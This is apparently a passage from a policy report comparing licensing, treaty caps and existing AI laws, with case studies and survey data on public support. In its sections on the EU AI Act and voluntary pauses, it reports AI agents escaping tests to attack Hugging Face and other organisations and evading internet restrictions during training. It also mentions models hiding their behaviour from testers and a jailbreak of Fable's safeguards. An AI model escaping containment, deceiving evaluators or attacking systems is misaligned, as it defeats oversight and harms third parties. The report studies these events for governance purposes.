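MIRI's other objection is that one country can't do this alone. It estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Even an agreement between the United States and China would probably last only a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere, because developers in a third country would catch up. MIRI adds that it's unclear how long it would take to get from the current frontier to superintelligence, so these figures don't measure when the danger would arrive.

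Unlike a pause, a licensing agency's 60-day review of a finished model would let the developer keep working on the next one, so it would lose 60 days of sales but little research time. A 60-day wait before training would set the developer back more. It could use up a third of a six-month lead, though a developer that applied early enough would not lose another third with every new model. Fist and colleagues would lengthen the American lead over China to allow more time for managing the risks. A longer lead helps an American regulator but makes a common limit less attractive to China.

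A licence could work fairly well against misuse, because testers can ask a model to break into a computer or help with a weapon and see how well it does. It is a much less convincing safeguard against a system that hides from testers what it would do after release. Someone who thinks such a system is likely to appear soon has good reason to prefer a treaty cap, provided enough governments would accept it.

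### Beyond the regulator's reach

A company that can't get a licence at home might move abroad. For the run above, it would need 100,000 chips and a new site to hold them. The home government would probably notice, and if the chips fall under its export controls, it could refuse to let them leave. It would find it much harder to stop researchers from taking jobs abroad.

Foreign developers often want to sell in the regulator's country, which gives it some power over them. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the EU to let companies into their combined markets only after independent audits and tests before release. This could influence even American companies whose own government required nothing of them. But the rule would apply to sales, so a company that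 trained a model and used it internally, for example to automate its research, would lose nothing until it had a product to sell.

State-run projects are a bigger gap in licensing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses commercial power stations, but the US Energy Department has run its weapons reactors outside that system. A government could exempt its own AI laboratories in the same way. A treaty is clearly better here in principle, because it binds governments and can cover their armed forces, but getting a government to admit inspectors to its most secret laboratory would be hard.

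Neither licensing nor a treaty cap can recall a model once its weights, the numbers that make it work, are public. The agency can withdraw the developer's licence, but thousands of people may already have copies. ControlAI would require a further licence for applications built on a licensed model, with automatic approval for those close to an existing one. That requirement could be enforced against businesses, but hardly against someone who modifies a copy at home. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, expects highly capable AI to spread to consumer hardware, where controls would be far more intrusive. A treaty cap would prevent new models above the limit but leave the old copies in circulation.

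Whoever steals a model's weights can use them as if they had been published. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. He suggests that Congress make the companies fix this before they train more powerful models. That requirement would in practice be a licence condition, and it could help the United States even if no other country adopted it.

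### Certifying whole jurisdictions

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues proposed combining national regulation with international pressure. Each government would regulate its own developers. An international organisation would set minimum standards, check whether governments enforced them, and certify countries rather than companies or models. Certified countries would refuse to import goods from uncertified ones if the goods contained AI or were made using it. They could also refuse to sell AI chips to those countries.

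Aviation already works partly like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other countries' regulators meet the standards of the UN's aviation agency. In January 2014 it downgraded India, so Indian airlines couldn't add new flights to the United States. India hired more inspectors and regained its rating in April 2015. The airlines had a commercial reason to want their own regulator to improve, and nobody had to threaten India with force.

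If a company in a certified country obtained a licence for the 3 × 10²⁶ run, other countries would accept it without repeating the review. If the company's government approved the run without looking at the evidence, the organisation could suspend the whole country's certificate. That would hurt its other AI exporters, who would presumably complain. Certification is a way to enforce a standard, which could be anything from basic testing to MIRI's cap.

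The process would be far too slow to stop an 87-day training run. It could only work by deterring governments from permitting one, and it would be most effective against middle-sized countries that depend on trade. Few countries could afford to stop importing everything that American or Chinese companies made with the help of AI, and customs officers would have trouble identifying those goods. The proposal also leaves out military AI, as its title indicates.

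More modest versions might be easier to start. Rasser wants allies to recognise one another's security reviews, which would save developers from repeating the same tests in each country. Benefit-sharing, as in Lawfare's "Chips for Peace" framework, could also help, because countries that gain from joining have less reason to see the standard as a way for the leading states to keep them behind.

### A cartel of states and companies

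Vaynman and Volpe, who proposed the AI cartel mentioned earlier, start from the difficulty of verifying any limit on AI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI are often the same system, so inspectors checking one would have to look deep into the other, exposing both military and commercial secrets. Nuclear weapons programs were easier to inspect because they needed distinctive plants that did little else.

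The cartel's members would therefore agree on features that mark a system as military or civilian, such as verifiable watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies that joined would keep their access to markets, and might also get higher prices from governments for compliant products and help with compliance costs.

The cartel wouldn't limit the size of a training run. A company could do the 3 × 10²⁶ run as long as the resulting system followed the rules for its kind, so the proposal doesn't directly address the risk of a civilian model escaping control. But it might make a later cap easier to verify. If military systems ran on separate hardware, a government could open its civilian data centres to inspectors with less fear of exposing its armed forces. Inspectors would still need another way to check the military sites, where a government determined to exceed the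 cap would put the run.

The members could extend the arrangement to training by agreeing on a maximum model size and refusing to supply anyone who exceeded it. But competition law generally forbids rival companies from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and a joint promise to train smaller models could look like such an agreement. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) addresses this risk for AI companies considering joint action on safety. Congress could exempt the agreement, but that would let the largest developers help write a limit that also applies to their smaller competitors.

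## What laws on AI developers have done so far

Laws on AI developers so far mostly cover what developers publish, report and release. Licences for AI training are still only a proposal. The main laws, in the European Union, California, New York and China, give no official a clear power to stop a training run. In the publicly known cases of training runs stopping over safety in 2026, the companies halted the runs themselves.

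### The EU AI Act

The European Union has the strongest law on paper. Under the AI Act, anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it and publish a summary of its training data. If a model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that it poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must also test it, reduce the dangers, guard it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists dangers including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

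The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, it can first demand documents, then examine the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary, and finally ask for changes. Those changes can include restricting a model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it (*Article 93*, European Commission website).

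The largest fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which for a company the size of Alphabet would be more than €9 billion. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web points out that a company can be fined just for refusing information or blocking an evaluation. Article 101 of the Act sets the maximum for those refusals at 3 per cent too, although Christoph gives it as 1 per cent.

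None of these powers clearly covers a training run. The European Commission explains in its questions and answers that the rules apply to providers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based. Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and exempts military AI altogether.

The Act gives the Commission some early warning. A developer must notify it within two weeks of learning that training a model will take more than 10²⁵ operations. This notice can come well before training ends, and the Commission could warn the developer that it might keep the finished model off the European market. Such a warning would matter to a company that wanted European customers, but not to one training a model only for its own research.

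The first real dispute is about this boundary. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. According to The Financial Express, the Commission was talking to both companies by 31 July.

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that both companies volunteered documents, but that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Some lawyers think the research exemption covers these incidents. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but they apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market.

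Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports a different argument from people familiar with the case, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That reading would cover more of a developer's internal work, because a developer can assess risks badly without anything escaping. But a fine for poor risk assessment would not require the developer to stop training.

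So far the AI Office has sent developers formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies.

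Enforcement of Europe's law on online platforms suggests that a case might take two years to reach a first fine. The Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023 and first fined it in December 2025. The 87-day training run in the licensing example could have been completed about eight times in that period. The AI Office also has fewer people than the platform team had, and Christoph cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Many models already in use are outside its powers for now because older ones generally have until August 2027 to comply (Wilson Sonsini, 2026).

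### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, which the EU's rules cover less directly.

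SB 53 gives California no power to halt a training run. The law could still have that effect if a company's own framework promised to stop at some level of danger, because continuing would then be illegal. However, the company writes the framework and can change it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small, since it would add only about a quarter of 1 per cent to the cost of the roughly $400 million training run in the earlier example.

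In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI said that it had complied and that the group had misread the framework. No penalty appears to have followed. The dispute shows a weakness of enforcing a company's own promises, since a vague promise is harder to break.

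SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. These include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so whether OpenAI had to report it depends on whether the agents deceived the company in a way that showed such a risk, which lawyers could dispute for months.

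New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, though registration began in November 2026. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped that ban and closely follows California's, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Illinois also has a frontier AI measure, SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster covered in July 2026 in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

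Two other California bills deal with the people who would check AI developers. As first drafted, SB 813 would have had the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and let the public report auditors' misconduct. Both bills could give regulators better evidence, but neither draft gave anyone the power to stop a training run.

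The federal government once received more information about training than these laws provide. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report plans to train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so those laws may not last either.

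### China's registration system

China comes closest to requiring a licence, but the requirement applies to offering AI services to the public, not to training models. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice this covers most chatbots. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

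The assessment mainly covers a model's outputs. Under national standards, companies prepare at least 2,000 test questions on 31 kinds of risk, including threats to the political system, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A model that passed could still be good at hacking or hard to control.

China's regulator enforces the rules. In the first phase of a campaign in spring 2025, it took action against more than 3,500 AI products for offences that included offering services without registration. But the 2023 rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory could train a model of any size without registering it.

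The text probably understates what the Chinese government could do. In November 2020, regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. A government with that power could very likely stop a training run without an AI law. The difficulty would be getting the government to want to stop one, and showing other countries that it had.

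| Law | When it applies | Largest penalty | Power over a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model placed on the EU market, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | 3% of turnover or €15 million | None directly, but the Commission can keep the finished model off the market |
| California SB 53 | Developer above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | $1 million per violation | None, unless the developer's own framework promises to stop |
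| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | None |
| China's 2023 rules | Generative AI offered to the public in China | Depends on other laws, and officials can suspend the service | None |

None of these laws would stop a developer from doing the 3 × 10²⁶ run on 100,000 chips from the licensing example. Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, argued in Persuasion that checks before release are far from enough, because he thinks the main danger is in developing superintelligence at all. He wants the United States to ban it at home and work for an international prohibition. If a country tries to develop superintelligence anyway, he suggests responding with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation, which are much milder than MIRI's proposed responses.

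### The order against Fable 5

The US government acted faster in June 2026, without using any of these laws. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

Anthropic received the Commerce Department's order by letter at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order, described earlier, barred foreign users and led Anthropic to turn both models off for everyone.

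On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and users had both models back the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government had issued an order three days after the models' release, and the company had complied within hours, which is faster than any treaty inspectorate could realistically manage.

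The speed depended on a doubtful use of the law. The "is-informed" letter was a private notice that one company now needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for it. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations covers goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown knows of no earlier case in which Section 744.22(b) justified a worldwide rule covering every foreign person.

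It's also unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export, since customers send a question and get an answer without receiving a copy of the model. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. Congress has been considering a bill to extend export controls to such access, which suggests the department did not already have that power.

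Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds unconvincing the government's probable answer that foreign laboratories can acquire the technology by training their own models on the replies. An engineer can also, with enough work, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the regulations don't treat showing someone that version as an export.

No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The department could therefore send a similar letter at any time.

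Such a letter might also affect training. A company that trains a model in the United States with American staff exports nothing. But many AI researchers are foreign nationals, and the June order covered those at Anthropic. The Harvard Law Review essay accepts that letting a foreign employee work with a model's weights probably counts as releasing technology. The department may therefore have a stronger legal case for restricting foreign engineers who work on an unfinished model than it had for restricting foreign customers. Such an order would not ban a training run, but it could remove enough staff to make continuing impractical.

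It is unclear how much danger the order removed. It followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to find software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic says that weaker models found the same flaws and that all eight models it tested could write the same code. If so, turning off Fable did almost nothing to limit what an attacker could do. Anthropic benefits from that account, though it also reports that government testers judged both its old and new safeguards extremely strong.

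Anthropic also added a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. This is one of the few measured changes in safety to come from a government action on AI in 2026. But the figure is Anthropic's own and covers only one technique. With the filter, harmless programming work is also blocked more often.

The order has changed how companies treat formally voluntary requests. An executive order of 2 June had invited developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, told a House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored that process. OpenAI had already limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable,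 Mythos AI models*.

### Promises and pauses

The federal government's main agreement with developers since then is voluntary. On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

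Companies' record on the earlier promises they made to the White House in 2023 gives some idea of what to expect. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well their public conduct matched those promises. The average score was a little over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17 per cent. Companies can keep a promise without publishing the evidence, so actual compliance may be higher, especially on security measures that they have reason to keep secret.

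AI developers have voluntarily paused some training, which no law has made them do. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had paused training in riskier environments for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills.

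On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past internet restrictions during a training run and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools, the Press Trust of India reported. Soon afterwards, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

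These pauses must have been expensive, and no regulator is known to have ordered them. A supporter of self-regulation could fairly argue that the companies saw the problem first, understood it best and acted sooner than an agency would have. The evidence from 2026 largely supports this. The AI Office was still assessing the companies' answers in December, five months after the attack on Hugging Face.

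OpenAI paused after its agents had attacked another company, and it alone decided when it was safe to start again. A company can also withdraw a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Its reasoning is easy to follow, and the best argument for a law that binds all developers is the same: a careful company that stops alone may lose its place to a careless one.

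So far, laws on AI developers have mostly given regulators and the public more access to information. Before its powers began, the EU spent months asking to see Anthropic's Mythos model, and the company agreed only in June 2026, according to The Next Web. After the summer's attacks, the AI Office could reject the documents that companies had volunteered, demand better ones, and fine companies for misleading answers. Californians can read the largest developers' safety frameworks, and a company that ignores its own framework now risks a penalty as well as damage to its reputation.

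The laws may also have influenced the pauses indirectly. OpenAI knew in August that European regulators were asking questions and that more rules were coming. But it also had customers to reassure and a serious security problem to fix, so there is no way to tell how much the laws contributed.

### Compliance and results

The requirements of a law on AI developers reveal little about what it achieves, and its usefulness doesn't depend only on how widely developers obey it. Evidence on compliance is thin. The best official figure comes from the AI Office's other set of August requests. According to Mondaq, the office wrote to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks. The duty to publish a summary had applied to new models for a year, and it is one of the easier ones to meet.

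An older New York City law shows how badly compliance can go when companies decide for themselves whether a rule applies. Since July 2023, employers there who use certain hiring software have had to publish an independent bias audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18. They couldn't say how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer could decide that its software had too little influence on hiring to be covered. Frontier AI developers are far fewer and easier to watch, and a threshold based on training compute leaves less room for interpretation. But developers would still have plenty of room to interpret terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "adequate safeguards".

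Nobody has measured whether any of these laws has made a catastrophe less likely. Measuring this would be hard even with good data, because serious incidents are rare. If AI agents escaped from tests at random, about four times a year on average, there would be two or fewer escapes in about a quarter of years even if the law never changed. A regulator that saw the number fall from four to two could not conclude that its rules were working. Mandatory reporting could also raise the number of known incidents at first, by revealing ones that companies previously did not disclose.

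### The Boeing 737 MAX

A stronger law would still depend on the people enforcing it. AI developers have more money, computing power and expertise than the agencies that might license them, and a regulator that relies on a company for all three may end up serving it. Economists call this regulatory capture. Aviation is a good test of this risk because aircraft makers need official approval before sale, and supporters of licensing want a similar requirement for AI.

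The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it added software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilot. MCAS originally relied on a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and an inspector general's report in 2021 found that the FAA had not fully understood MCAS when it certified the aircraft in 2017.

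In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. The FAA then estimated that without a fix there might be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way and killed another 157 people.

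The transport committee of the US House of Representatives blamed Boeing and the FAA in a September 2020 report. It found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. The Boeing employees who worked for the FAA also had divided loyalties. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines.

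The worry about captured regulators is therefore well founded, even in an industry with licences, inspectors and a century of experience. But the same system has made flying very safe. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of an American passenger airline killed more than one person. Delegation worked well for familiar technology but failed on a new system whose maker understood it better than the regulator did and had reasons to play down the change. An AI regulator would face the same problem with almost every new model.

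The FAA also had help that an AI regulator may lack. Crash investigators recovered the flight recorders and could establish what had gone wrong. Foreign regulators also acted first. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash and the EU a day later, while the FAA waited until 13 March. If one government's regulator is too close to a company, another's may not be, which is an argument for giving several regulators the power to keep an AI model out of their markets. That power is less useful if the harm happens inside the laboratory, where only the home government has authority.

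Some conditions for regulatory capture already exist in AI. In June, Anthropic offered the US government a "significant compute allocation" for testing and staff to work alongside government evaluators. Government testers have a small budget and need that help, but Anthropic would then supply some of the staff and compute used to judge its own models. The auditors promised in the White House accord could face a similar conflict of interest if the companies choose and pay them.

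There is little direct evidence that capture has happened. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen thought companies influenced policy by setting the agenda, and many mentioned lobbying and control over information. These are informed opinions, and they don't show that company influence weakened any particular rule.

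An agency can also be too easily influenced by a company's rivals. The report that led to the Fable order came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic but also sells its own AI models. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler wouldn't confirm that, and insisted the order was based on the government's own assessment of the risk. No other agency had to review the letter before it went out. A published standard and written reasons would have made it easier to tell whether the government was protecting the public or one company's competitors.

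## Public support, government consent and accountability

Most survey respondents want governments to control AI more tightly. Pollsters have mostly asked about safety rules, less often about a pause or a ban, and almost never about how to respond to a state that breaks a treaty.

### Surveys on rules, pauses and bans

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, made the widest comparison. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In all seven countries, respondents on average agreed that "AI requires regulation". Respondents then chose between pairs of invented proposals that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or companies, and applied nationally or internationally.

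Proposals that put safety first won 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. International rules won only about 3 points more often than national ones, or a little under 52 per cent of the time. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK preferred international rules, Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. International rules therefore have the least public appeal in the United States and China, the two countries that a treaty cap needs most. The proposals concerned AI in the workplace, policing and war, not limits on training, so the results are only a rough guide to public opinion on a cap.

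The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved it safe (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Support was similar in 2023, when about 60 per cent of Americans favoured the six-month pause, according to a poll cited in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026).

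A ban gets much less support when people can choose something milder. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely American voters, conducted on 10 and 11 June (*AI Safety Majority Report*, AI Policy Institute, 2026). They preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 per cent to 8, and to an outright ban on more powerful systems by 66 per cent to 21. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Future of Life Institute's result. A pause ends once developers have proved that their systems are safe, and someone who would accept a pause rather than unregulated development may still prefer standards to either.

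The choice between standards and a ban resembles the choice between licensing and a treaty cap, although standards need not involve a licence. A British poll came closer to asking about licensing. YouGov surveyed 2,344 adults in January 2025 for ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Of those surveyed, 87 per cent would support a law making developers prove that their systems are safe before release, and 60 per cent would outlaw AI smarter than humans. In the United States, Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a 2023 poll in which 56 per cent of voters supported a federal agency to regulate AI. ControlAI and Public Citizen both want tighter rules, so more polls from sponsors with no stake in the answer would be useful.

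RAND's *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 78 per cent rated the importance of overseeing the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher, and 48 per cent gave it a 10. When asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above", followed by partnerships between countries and partnerships between government and business.

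Respondents who cared more about oversight were more likely to choose a multinational partnership, with each extra point on the scale raising the odds of choosing one over "none of the above" by about 23 per cent. Worry about Chinese leadership in AI had no clear effect on that choice, though 72 per cent of respondents rated their worry at 6 or higher. But a partnership that operates advanced AI could be a shared international laboratory, which is almost the opposite of a treaty that stops everyone from training advanced models.

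People who want oversight may still object to particular ways of imposing it. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a Morning Consult survey of 1,976 American adults in February 2026, in which 45 per cent opposed using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply with the government and 35 per cent supported it. The survey was largely about military uses of AI, so some opponents may have wanted companies to be stricter than the government.

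### Support for a treaty and support for force

There appears to be no published survey on whether governments should impose sanctions on, or attack, a state that breaks an AI treaty. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, has surveyed Americans on a related question about weapons. After a briefing and arguments from both sides, 74 per cent wanted their government to work towards a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons and an international agency to enforce it, compared with 81 per cent in 2024. Republicans and Democrats gave almost the same answers. However, an agency can enforce a ban by inspecting factories or calling for sanctions, so a person can support one without supporting military attacks.

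Two very small experiments directly tested whether people would support using force. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, describes a pilot with 42 members of a related chat group. About half had to imagine being the American president. They read that a Chinese AI system was rapidly improving itself, that China would soon give it control of the Chinese military, and that their advisers unanimously recommended an immediate strike with "all available capabilities". Of this group, 38 per cent authorised the strike. If the group had 21 members, that is eight people, and the true share among similar people could easily be anywhere from 20 to 60 per cent.

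In *Mikko's Shortform*, Mikko put a similar scenario to about 40 Americans, and 90 per cent of conservatives and 20 per cent of liberals authorised the strike. Both groups still favoured international cooperation on AI, and on average respondents agreed strongly that no country should have sole control of superintelligence. A reader replied that people would probably say the same about sole control of anything.

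China had not broken a treaty in either scenario, and an attack was the only option the advisers offered. The results show that some people would use force in a frightening enough emergency, but not how many would use it to enforce a cap on training.

Larger polls exist on the attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. In November 2025, 60 per cent of Americans approved of that summer's airstrike on Iran's nuclear sites (Reagan Foundation, 2025). After the much larger attack of February 2026, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 27 per cent approved, 43 per cent disapproved and 29 per cent were unsure (The Independent, *Only one in four Americans support Trump's airstrikes on Iran, poll finds*, 2026). Later in March, about six in ten opposed sending ground troops (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The pollsters worded their questions differently, and the November respondents were judging an operation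 that had already ended. Even so, approval of a short raid on nuclear sites clearly didn't extend to a war with wider aims.

Public support also depends on which country is the target. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked people in Britain and the United States whether they would support attacking the nuclear sites of a country developing a bomb. Support was about 13 percentage points lower in Britain and 11 points lower in the United States when the country was a democracy. If the same holds for data centres, the public would be less willing to enforce a cap against a democracy than against another state that had exceeded it by the same amount.

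Pollsters who ask about a treaty usually mention the danger it would prevent but not what enforcing it would require. Suppose two-thirds of voters support a cap on AI development, and half of those would also support bombing a state that broke it. Only a third of voters then support both, so a government that signed the treaty with a large majority behind it could lose that majority at the first violation.

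The violation might also weaken support for the cap. In a Gallup survey, 39 per cent of Americans supported developing autonomous weapons and 48 per cent opposed it, but 53 per cent were in favour if other countries developed them first. Voters who learned that a rival had secretly exceeded the cap might similarly want their own country to catch up, and a politician would find that easier and less frightening to propose than an airstrike.

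### What governments have agreed to

Governments have found it easier to agree that advanced AI is dangerous than to limit it. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic risks but set no limits. In February 2025, 58 countries endorsed a declaration in Paris on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined to sign, according to TRT World. The British government said the text was unclear about global governance and said too little about national security, so Britain was not simply objecting to international rules.

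The American objection was broader. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". An international inspectorate with power over American training runs would clearly fall under that objection. Yet the day before, Trump had offered to lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". His administration was therefore willing to support international verification, at least for biological weapons.

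China has been friendlier to international institutions, but it hasn't proposed a cap either. In July 2025 it announced plans for a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, and Xi Jinping promoted the idea at a summit in South Korea that November. According to TRT World, the organization would aim for equal access to AI and try to ease restrictions on hardware. Enforcing a treaty cap would require the power to deny chips to states that broke the treaty or stayed out of it. China's proposal would make chips easier to get, which is understandable given that China is subject to American export controls.

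Axios, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), reported that the United States and China had agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks, in addition to the channel for AI incidents described earlier. The United States called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune, so it is doubtful that the two governments have agreed on the subject. A later plan to compare testing methods could help with verification, but neither government has publicly accepted a limit on training or a right for the other to enforce one.

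Most states have no frontier developer and have had little part in these discussions. In 2024, a UN advisory body found that 118 countries belonged to none of the seven prominent international AI governance initiatives it examined. These states have reasons to want common rules, because an accident in California or Shenzhen could harm them as much as anyone. They also want access to the technology. TRT World argues that a country can't fully enforce its own standards if its AI systems and chips come from abroad, because its regulators can't audit or change them. A treaty that concentrated chips in fewer hands might make this dependence permanent.

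Some legislators want stricter limits on AI than their governments do. ControlAI's founder writes in Persuasion that more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have called for binding limits on superintelligence, up to a ban. The measures he proposes do not include force, so support for his campaign does not imply support for airstrikes.

### Who decides, and who can object

The table compares the use of force under MIRI's draft treaty with licensing by a single government in a country with elections and independent courts.

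| | Force under the draft treaty | Licensing by one government |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Members agree in advance, outsiders do not | Citizens can vote the government out, foreigners cannot |
| Equal treatment | One cap for everyone, but two states decide | One rule for all developers, but large ones have more influence |
| Due process | A member can attack before anyone rules on the evidence | A developer can usually demand reasons and go to court |
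| Remedy for error | A review afterwards, without compensation | The agency can restore the licence, and a court may award damages |
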